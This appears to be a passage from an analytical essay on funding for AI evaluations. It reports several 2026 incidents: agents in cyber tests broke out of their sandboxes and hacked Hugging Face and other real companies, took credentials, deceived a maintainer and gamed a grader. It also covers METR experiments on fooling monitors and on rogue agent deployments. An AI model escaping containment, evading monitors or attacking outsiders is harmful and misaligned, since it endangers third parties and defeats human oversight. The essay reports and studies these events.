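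METR's November report on Anthropic is an early indication of how much that position is worth. Publishing such an alarming finding counts in METR's favour, though evidence of rapid progress can also impress investors. Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, so readers had to rely on METR's judgement of it. The OpenAI assessments will take longer to judge, since Transluce was not due to start until December and Apollo Research's work runs for four months.

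## Can evaluation work itself increase risk?

While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, the models broke into another company. The researchers who spent six days at OpenAI were there because of this incident. Within two months, similar accidents came to light at Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute. Evaluations may also add to risk less visibly, because a hard benchmark shows developers where their models fail and gives them something to train on.

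### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran this test itself, using ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. According to *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026), academics designed the benchmark, while AI companies commented on the design, arranged access to their models and helped run some of the experiments.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of the damage. In July its agents got out of their isolated environment, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and took credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. By 19 July they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

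OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, paused some training, and tightened its controls. When a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation, OpenAI now requires an automated system to monitor the model's written reasoning. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

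Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to review only the events of 7 to 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the preceding weeks, which the review left out, OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

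### One testing firm, four developers

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of those runs, the earliest from April, Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The six runs used an environment supplied by Irregular, an outside testing firm. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

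In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real, whereas an unreleased research model stopped. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

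Other developers then reported accidents in Irregular's tests. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had exploited a real website. Meta confirmed a case the same week and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, in a statement quoted in CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites a person familiar with the matter who said the model had also changed internal systems at the company it hacked.

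In Google's case, Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May, but the public learned of it only in September, when the Wall Street Journal reported it. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google thought it did not need to announce this because its safety checks had worked as intended and the model had stopped each time. If other developers reason the same way, the known cases are an undercount.

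| Test | Who ran it | Consequence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models, July | OpenAI | Break-in at Hugging Face and at one of OpenAI's own clusters | Stronger isolation and compulsory monitoring |
| Claude models, from April | Anthropic, in Irregular's environment | Three organisations breached | Cyber tests stopped; more monitoring and closer checks on suppliers |
| OpenAI models, reported to OpenAI in July | Irregular | One real website breached | Tests paused; OpenAI promised to review its approach to outside testing |
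| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, disclosed in August | Irregular | One company breached | Meta began an investigation |
| Google's Gemini, May | Irregular | Three companies breached; no harm, according to Google | Companies informed; Irregular changed its testing processes |
| Claude and OpenAI models, July | UK AI Security Institute | 19 unsanctioned actions; no real-world harm found | Tighter internet controls and live monitoring |

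Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all the public disclosures about the firm's tests to one underlying issue, which began with a single test scenario. This seems inconsistent with Anthropic's account, in which each of the three incidents involved a different scenario. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* cites security experts who thought the firm had left key questions unanswered, and notes that Irregular did not give the total number of incidents.

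The same weakness could affect four competitors because they all used the same supplier. Irregular also typically had only 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a model's release. It says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, a batch of 5,000 runs would have about a 39% chance of containing at least one incident.

### The British tests

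The AI Security Institute's case was different because the institute had deliberately given the models internet access, to see what they could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of these were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, and one was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. The institute stopped all the runs within about an hour of its security alert. It found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because someone was vigilant.

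The institute now requires a specific justification for giving models internet access. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test, and extra checks that every task has a legitimate solution. The evaluation began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so the institute had at least some reason to review its controls beforehand.

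### How much was carelessness?

Most of the cases involving Irregular look like ordinary carelessness. Somebody should have been reading the logs and should have checked whether the machines could reach the internet. Anthropic accepts that either precaution could have exposed the problem sooner. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, got past a working barrier by using flaws nobody knew about. But OpenAI already had a monitoring system that it wasn't using on these tests. It estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems.

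Better precautions may not be enough for long. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think stronger security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Irregular, which has an interest in describing the problem as fixable, thinks existing safeguards could have prevented most incidents like its own, but accepts that this may not be true of stronger models.

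Some of the danger comes from removing safeguards, which evaluators do to learn what the underlying model can do. After the break-in, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that adding the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its own incidents. The versions that attacked outsiders' systems were therefore ones that no customer could have used.

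Difficult tasks add to the risk. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another while planning the break-in. Agents that could not find a legitimate solution kept looking for another way to succeed. The British institute also suspects that nearly impossible tasks encourage rule-breaking, although some of its agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. The harder tests Open Philanthropy asked for in 2025 were a sensible response to saturated benchmarks, but they need much stronger containment than multiple-choice questions do.

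Containment can also make a test less accurate. Irregular argues that some evaluations need controlled internet access because real attackers have it, but Semafor reports that the firm has since cut off all access for the models it tests. If evaluators do this everywhere, a low score will be even weaker evidence that a model is safe, because the tests will leave out something an attacker would certainly use.

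Stopping evaluations would not remove the danger, however. OpenAI's agents first communicated without permission and reached the internet during training runs in May. A developer that never tested its models for hacking would still have to contain them during training, and would know less about what they could do. The incidents are therefore a strong argument against running these tests with 2024's precautions, but a much weaker one against running them at all. They are also evidence that testing can itself cause harm. An evaluator now has to show that a test is worth the risk to people outside it, as a laboratory does when it works with a dangerous pathogen.

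### Had donors paid for the faulty tests?

Open Philanthropy's *Pattern Labs* records a February 2024 grant of $6.8 million over two years to the firm for software and analysis to reduce the security risks of advanced technologies. Pattern Labs later became Irregular, the firm at the centre of most of the incidents, so philanthropy helped to build it.

The link to the incidents is weaker. The grant's term would have ended around February 2026, two months before the earliest known case, and Irregular had other money by then. In September 2025, it announced $80 million in funding led by two venture capital firms and said it was earning millions of dollars a year (Irregular, 2025). Its customers were AI companies. Taxpayers fund the British institute, and OpenAI ran its own test. METR does depend on donations, but it came in afterwards to investigate OpenAI's case, and both Anthropic and the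 institute planned to have it review theirs.

A funder could still learn from the grant that it can set conditions on containment while an evaluator is small and needs the money, but has little influence once the evaluator is funded by venture capital and developer contracts.

### Tests as training material

Reinforcement learning requires a task, an environment that can be reset, and an automatic way of scoring attempts. A good benchmark for agents has all three. Each ExploitGym task includes a target that the agent can reset and a hidden value it can obtain only by breaking in. Wang, Schiller and colleagues built it to measure a danger, but a developer could use tasks like these to train a model to hack better.

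A benchmark can guide development even if the developer never trains a model on its questions. The developer can test several versions of a model and continue with the one that scores best.

One worry in the dispute over FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, was that evaluation work could itself increase risk. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, but Epoch AI did not disclose this until 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced o3's record score. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, wrote in January 2025 that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the funding earlier. He accepted that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

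OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI held back a separate set to check the company's results, and Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed that OpenAI had kept this agreement, but he could not vouch for the score until Epoch AI had run its own test. No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. But a company could keep such a promise and still use the benchmark to choose between methods. People who contributed because they wanted the public to understand AI better had reason to feel misled.

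The skills used to build benchmarks are also useful to developers. In April 2025 Besiroglu and two colleagues from Epoch AI founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI agents and hopes to see all work automated.

There is much less direct evidence of developers training models on tasks written for safety purposes than there is of accidents. The clearest example of a test shaping training is benign. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI began building training environments that teach models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them. This should make the models safer, though staying on task also makes an agent a better product.

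### Would developers have built them anyway?

Defenders of evaluations can reply that AI companies would build hard tests whether or not donors paid for any. OpenAI, for example, commissioned FrontierMath when it wanted a harder mathematics test. A leading developer could easily have afforded the $25 million that Open Philanthropy awarded through its 2023 call. On this view, a donor-funded benchmark saves companies some money and perhaps a few months, but it also gives the public results that a company might have kept private.

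The reply is weaker when a developer lacks something other than money. Mathematicians or biologists who would refuse to work for an AI company may write questions for a nonprofit, and the company can then use those questions. A public benchmark also gives every developer the same target, including those that could not have built the benchmark themselves.

How much a benchmark helps AI companies improve their models depends on what it tests. Companies have little commercial use for a model that can advise on making a pathogen, so a test of that ability probably speeds up their research very little. But they badly want models that are good at machine-learning engineering, so RE-Bench and similar tests are the most likely to do harm by speeding up research. These tests are also among the hardest to give up, because they measure the ability that most worries people who fear runaway progress.

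Withholding the tasks reduces the problem but makes the evaluation less open. ExploitGym's paper and code were public, and some of OpenAI's agents read both after reaching the internet. They learned that the published version of the test checked how an agent had found its answer as well as whether the answer was right. Many already had the right answer but kept attacking Hugging Face to try to satisfy the check on how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not include.

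## Would the money and people have done more elsewhere?

If AI companies would have built many of these tests anyway, donors could have spent their money on things that companies won't pay for. Some people in AI safety think donors should have done so, and they regret that talented people went into evaluations at least as much as they regret the money spent. Public records give a rough idea of how many people and how much money went into evaluations, but much less idea of what they would have achieved elsewhere.

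### What donors paid

Open Philanthropy awarded $25 million through its 2023 call, including $1,045,620 to Princeton University for a software engineering benchmark. defun (2024), in *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?*, objected that at least two of the grants went to professors who were developing agents themselves. For its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy offered $200,000 to $5 million per grant, so five grants of the maximum size would have matched the 2023 total.

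METR got its first large sum from other donors. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a group of foundations and individual donors, raised about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration in which METR and RAND develop tests for dangerous capabilities. METR's share was about $17 million, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR's current list of supporters includes Schmidt Sciences, The Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute, but not Open Philanthropy.

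Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support* records a grant of $2,178,700 to Apollo, which followed an earlier one in June 2023. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists nine grants from Open Philanthropy since June 2022, totaling $47.8 million. Almost half of that came from a single grant in October 2026.

| Recipient | Donor | Sum | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark builders, through the 2023 call | Open Philanthropy | $25 million | By July 2024 |
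| Pattern Labs, later Irregular | Open Philanthropy | $6.8 million | February 2024 |
| Canary (METR and RAND) | Audacious Project | About $38 million | October 2024 |
| Apollo Research | Open Philanthropy | $2.2 million, plus the 2023 grant | After June 2023 |
| Epoch AI | Open Philanthropy, later Coefficient Giving | $47.8 million | June 2022 to October 2026 |
| METR | Various | About $71 million in commitments | Six months to August 2026 |

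These sums come to about $190 million, which is only a rough guide to spending on evaluations. Much of Epoch AI's work concerns data centres, chips and the economy. METR may not have received or spent all the money committed to it, and it has paid Epoch AI to help build a benchmark, so the total may count some money twice. But the table leaves out the 2025 call, what companies and governments spent on their own tests, and any grants donors kept private. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 survey of funders, also had to rely on Coefficient Giving's public grants.

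About half of the $190 million dates from 2026, and most of that came after Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, the best-known example of the 2023 if-then plan. Donors were therefore not simply paying for that plan.

### Two-thirds of the technical grants

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety funding*, an October 2024 forum post, sorted the technical grants in Open Philanthropy's database by subject, judging mostly by their names. By this count, Open Philanthropy had given $28 million to technical AI safety so far that year, 68% of it to evaluations and benchmarks. All other technical grants were on course to total $10.8 million for the year, down from $62.1 million in 2022.

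The user admitted that the classification contained errors, and the year was not over. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) put technical giving for all of 2024 at $46 million. If both figures cover the same kind of grant, evaluations received at least 41% of the money (if none of the remaining $18 million went to them) and at most about 80% (if all of it did). Their share of all the funder's AI giving was lower, because these totals exclude grants for policy work.

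Critics could reasonably conclude that the field's largest funder spent more in 2024 on measuring AI systems than on any other technical approach to making them safe, but it doesn't follow that the money came from the other approaches. On the forum user's projection, other technical grants fell by $51 million in two years, while evaluations would have received about $23 million in 2024. Even if all of that money would otherwise have gone to other technical work, it would explain less than half of the fall.

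Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, gave another explanation, which was that the funder had too few people to investigate grants and had trouble hiring more. The funder was also somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding when it looked for opportunities it was missing. For a time Ajeya Cotra was the only staff member who worked primarily on technical research grants, and she also ran the call for benchmarks. Her time was probably the scarce resource, and the call used a good deal of it.

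A lack of ready projects only partly excuses a funder, because funders can help create them. Alexander Berger, who wrote the Coefficient Giving letter, says that many of the funder's best grants became possible only after staff had recruited a founder or more or less built the organisation themselves. Nobody knows how many such organisations Open Philanthropy could have started in 2023 if it had put the same effort into safeguards or advocacy.

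In 2025 its technical giving more than tripled, to $157 million across more than 200 grants. Evaluations would have had to receive about $65 million of that for their share to match even the lower estimate for 2024.

Some of the money for evaluations would not otherwise have gone to AI safety. When the Audacious Project chose Canary in 2024, it also chose the Great Barrier Reef Foundation and a team of forensic anthropologists in Argentina. Without Canary, its donors might well have funded another project like those rather than AI lobbying.

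### Habryka's 60%

In early 2026, after Anthropic had rewritten its policy, Oliver Habryka called if-then commitments "dead". He argued that the decision to pursue them had influenced where people in AI safety worked more than any other decision. He estimated that about 60% of the field's talent and funding had moved to such plans, counting both the groups that built evaluations and the people at companies and in government who wrote commitments. He called this a huge waste of resources and wanted people to consider switching to direct advocacy. One participant who disagreed with parts of his argument conceded that Habryka's view of scaling policies had held up better than their own.

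Karnofsky replied that he thought the emphasis on evaluations came before the idea of commitments, and that evaluations had several benefits that did not depend on them. He also did not think that most people in AI safety worked on either. He had a stake in the argument as a former head of the main funder and an Anthropic employee. He had also been an unpaid adviser to METR, according to METR's *Holden Karnofsky*.

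Habryka believed that nearly half of all safety talent worked at Anthropic, and at first he wrote that most of its safety work in 2024 and 2025 revolved around the scaling policy. Karnofsky replied that this did not sound remotely right, because the policy had organised a lot of work that would have made sense without it. Habryka agreed that he had overstated this and lowered his estimate to 15–20% of the work at Anthropic.

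That revision makes the 60% hard to defend as a figure for the whole field. If half the talent is at Anthropic and at most a fifth of its work was due to the policy, Anthropic contributes no more than 10 percentage points. To reach 60%, everyone else in the field would have had to work on conditional plans. Habryka may have meant the 60% to cover only people outside the companies, because he said he was leaving the companies out of a related comparison. Neither man had a count of staff, so the figures are best read as impressions from people who know the field well.

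### Did METR drain talent?

Beth Barnes objected to the suggestion that METR had used up much of the community's talent. She said that only two or three of its employees had held full-time jobs in technical AI safety before they joined, and that she tried not to hire people away from other good work.

A reader named 14 METR staff who had been around AI safety for years. Barnes replied that most of them had not had a full-time technical job in the field. Some had worked on grants or policy, others had come straight from a degree, and two had joined only very recently. She accepted that her first claim had been too strong, but she did not agree that METR had done much harm to the supply of technical researchers. For comparison, she listed about 30 people at Anthropic with years of experience in technical safety. Another participant agreed with her about METR and thought Anthropic's effect on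 the rest of the field had been massive.

The exchange did not really settle Habryka's complaint, because he thought the field was shorter of generalists, organisers and good communicators than of technical researchers. Someone able to start an evaluation group might have started a campaign instead, and would not be included in a count of former safety researchers. Someone pointed out in reply that Coefficient Giving employs more people of this sort than METR does, and that the AI Security Institute is much larger than either METR or Apollo Research.

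METR probably needs experienced researchers more than it used to. In a fundraising appeal in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes explains that companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of training, so METR must hire people who might otherwise work at those companies and compete with the companies' pay. If it succeeds, the companies' safety teams will lose some researchers they might otherwise have had. Whether that is a loss depends on how much those teams can achieve under commercial pressure.

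### Lobbying and public campaigns

Habryka's preferred alternative was to tell lawmakers that AI might cause human extinction and to press for rules that would slow its development immediately, such as liability for harm, moratoriums on data centres and taxes on chips.

Advocates did get some results in these years. California's legislature passed SB 1047, though the governor vetoed it, and Senator Bernie Sanders and other members of Congress have called for a moratorium on data centres. Habryka admits that much of the support for such a moratorium comes from environmental worries that he considers confused. But no government has adopted a rule intended to slow the most advanced AI.

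Karnofsky takes this as stronger evidence against calls for a pause than against if-then commitments. He thinks Habryka compared a narrow goal, getting companies and governments to adopt scaling policies, with a broad one, direct regulation of any kind. He would instead compare scaling policies with something equally narrow, such as laws that deliberately slow AI, and direct regulation with the general practice of testing for danger, adding safeguards and being open about both. He thinks the testing approach has made more progress on either comparison, but concedes that someone with a different picture of the risk might consider all this progress worthless.

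Habryka judges a policy by how much it slows AI progress now and prepares for larger slowdowns later. By that standard, a law that makes companies publish their frameworks has achieved almost nothing, and the fact that such laws were easier to pass doesn't count in their favor.

Karnofsky and Habryka disagree less about timing than their tone suggests. Karnofsky believes, with hindsight, that a global pause in 2023 would have deprived researchers of valuable chances to study alignment while barely reducing the risk. Habryka doesn't think a short pause at any point in the last few years would have been useful by itself. Two years earlier, he would have said the ideal time to pause was when AI reached about the level he now expects in early 2027. But he thinks an early pause would have made later ones easier. He also says that support for a pause takes years to build, so people should have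 started asking for one well before the ideal time to pause.

Judging advocacy only by the laws it produced would be unfair, since it had much less support from large funders. One campaigner in the discussion complained that there was still no significant funding for public awareness. He suggested a fund that would pay projects according to how many people they reached and how many changed their minds, as measured by surveys, and thought it could easily spend millions. An underfunded approach may have achieved little in total and still be a better use of the next dollar. Coefficient Giving tries to compare areas this way, by asking what an additional dollar would do in each.

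Credit is also hard to divide between evaluators and advocacy groups. Advocacy groups sponsored California's SB 53, but they asked for something several companies already did, partly because evaluators had helped write the companies' policies. If either group had been absent, the law would probably have looked quite different.

### Demonstrations of dangerous behaviour

Funders could also have spent less on measuring what models can do and more on showing politicians and the public a model doing something alarming. ControlAI has found such cases easier to use than evaluation scores. In September 2026, Apollo Research's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, testified to the US Senate about scheming and warned that tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse.

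Donors had already partly funded this alternative, because Open Philanthropy supported Apollo Research as an evaluator. The hearing also took place two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, so it is hard to tell whether senators were responding to years of laboratory demonstrations or to an attack on a real company.

Another weakness of demonstrations is that a staged case of a model seeking power may persuade a senator but leave an expert unsure how often it would happen. METR gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misalignment in its first company-wide risk assessments. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that routinely deceived users or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, or to appear to finish them, but METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside an artificial scenario. Funding many more demonstrations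 might have brought more attention but less reliable evidence.

### Research on safeguards

The third alternative was to pay for mitigation directly, as some donors did. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main supporters of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million for 11 projects, including an Apollo Research system for detecting scheming agents by monitoring what they do.

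Safeguards improved in these years. Companies built classifiers to block weapons advice, and METR found that their monitoring systems had caught many cases of harmful behaviour by agents, though the systems varied in quality. A METR researcher who spent some weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning.

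The companies built these systems themselves, and outsiders can't easily tell how much donor-funded research contributed. But nobody would have known how well the monitors worked without attacking them. The choice between evaluation and mitigation is somewhat artificial here, since testing a safeguard is part of building it.

According to Coefficient Giving, better models had made safety experiments more practical by early 2025, and by then progress was limited by a lack of money and people rather than a lack of useful research directions. If so, a large call for mitigation research in 2023 might have found fewer good projects than the same call did two years later. This reasonably justifies the 2023 decision, but it does little to justify continuing to give evaluations the largest share through 2024, when the funder could have been training people and starting groups for the work it now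 wants to support.

Investing early in people might have been the best alternative. Coefficient Giving first funded the researcher training programme now called MATS in 2019, with a $250,000 grant, when it was a student side project. MATS now admits around 100 people to a cohort and reports that over 80% of its former participants work full-time in AI safety and security. (Berger discloses that his wife joined its staff in December.) The programme's figures do not show how many of these people would have entered the field without it. Still, the grant was small, and graduates could later work on whatever proved most useful.

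### METR's present account of its purpose

Barnes described METR's aims in the same discussion without relying on thresholds. She wants to stop an AI catastrophe from taking the world by surprise, and she thinks it helps to have an expert organisation independent of the companies. She thinks METR should keep trying to work out how dangerous current and near-future systems are.

She gave examples of how this might help. If political will becomes much greater one day, METR could help governments use it well. Its reviewers could find flaws in a company's safeguards that the company had missed. METR could also make it more likely that companies disclose their accidents and that someone analyses them properly. Habryka was glad that METR's staff had begun to speak publicly about risk and regulation, but he remained confused about how its work was supposed to make the world safer.

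METR's work has changed more visibly than its reasoning. In late 2025, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) announced that it would assess the risk from each company as a whole, because most of its earlier assessments had concerned a single model. It could then combine the company assessments into a judgement about the industry. The first such exercise covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February and March 2026. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

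This conclusion has a practical advantage over a test before release. A company may use a model internally for months before customers get it, and a test of the public version comes too late to reveal what happened in that time. Apollo Research made the same criticism in September 2026, writing that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

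METR also began to study monitoring. In one set of experiments, an agent had to complete an ordinary software task while secretly carrying out a second one, and another model read the record of its actions and tried to spot the second task. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) compares results for monitors and agents of different strengths to find out how much weaker, and so cheaper, a monitor can be than the model it watches. Earlier experiments had shown that monitors were very effective when they could read the agent's reasoning, because agents usually wrote down their plan for avoiding detection. However, a small model trained against a much larger monitor could learn to fool it. These experiments evaluate a safeguard rather than a dangerous ability, so a bad result points directly to something a developer can fix.

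Apollo Research has moved further towards mitigation. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and raised money from investors to sell tools that monitor coding agents. It still expects donors to fund its governance work and some of its research. To protect its purpose, it reserved board seats for directors independent of both the company and its funders, and gave the first to Daniel Kokotajlo. Donors who helped to start Apollo Research can count the monitoring tools as a return on their grants, as long as its new customers don't lead it to make its evaluations less strict.

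### What the main funder now says

Berger used to run his organisation's global health work and doubted that AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. In his March 2026 letter, he admits that people who expected rapid AI progress had predicted it much more accurately than he had. He cites METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index as signs that progress is not slowing. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser told Epoch AI (2026) that Coefficient Giving often took numbers from Epoch's reports for its new analysis of AI timelines, which he called a crux for its AI grants.

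Measurement therefore changed the mind of at least one skeptic who directs a great deal of money. The benefit is real but somewhat circular, since the funder paid for much of Epoch AI's work and then used it to decide how urgently to fund AI safety.

Coefficient Giving no longer presents evaluations as the centre of its plan. Berger writes that it has no single theory of change for making AI go well, and that it spreads its grants across work that seems useful in many futures. In 2026 it also opened Project Tailwind, which it describes as a search for founders who will build institutions to take on AI safety problems that nobody is responsible for. This kind of grantmaking is slow and laborious, but it might have produced more alternatives to evaluations in 2023. Coefficient Giving still funds measurement, and granted Epoch AI $22.7 million in October 2026.

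### Learning or retreat?

One participant in the exchange with Habryka thought METR and Apollo Research had moved away from the if-then strategy at least a year earlier. Habryka agreed that evaluators had turned towards informing politicians and the public, but thought they did so because commitments had failed.

The timing supports a more generous reading in METR's case. It announced company-wide assessments months before Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, and it had practical reasons to change. Its time-horizon tasks were nearly saturated, models could often detect that they were being tested, and companies were using their most capable systems internally long before any release. If METR had kept testing one finished model at a time despite these problems, it would have been failing to learn.

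But part of the change does look like a retreat. METR now says it "previously" prototyped linking safeguards to measured capabilities, and notes that many developers have adopted policies built on the idea. It doesn't mention that the most prominent of those policies no longer includes a promise to pause. The new aims are also much harder to fail at. If a developer had made and then broken the kind of promise about thresholds X and Y that the project proposed in 2022, the plan's failure would have been obvious. An organisation that wants to improve the world's understanding of AI risk can nearly always claim to have done so.

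METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report shows what evaluators can do in the new role. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) examined the argument using non-public information and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. Capability tests alone could not have produced this criticism, and an evaluator that wanted to please a company would not have published it. However, the review did not trigger any safeguard agreed in advance, and Anthropic was free to carry on.
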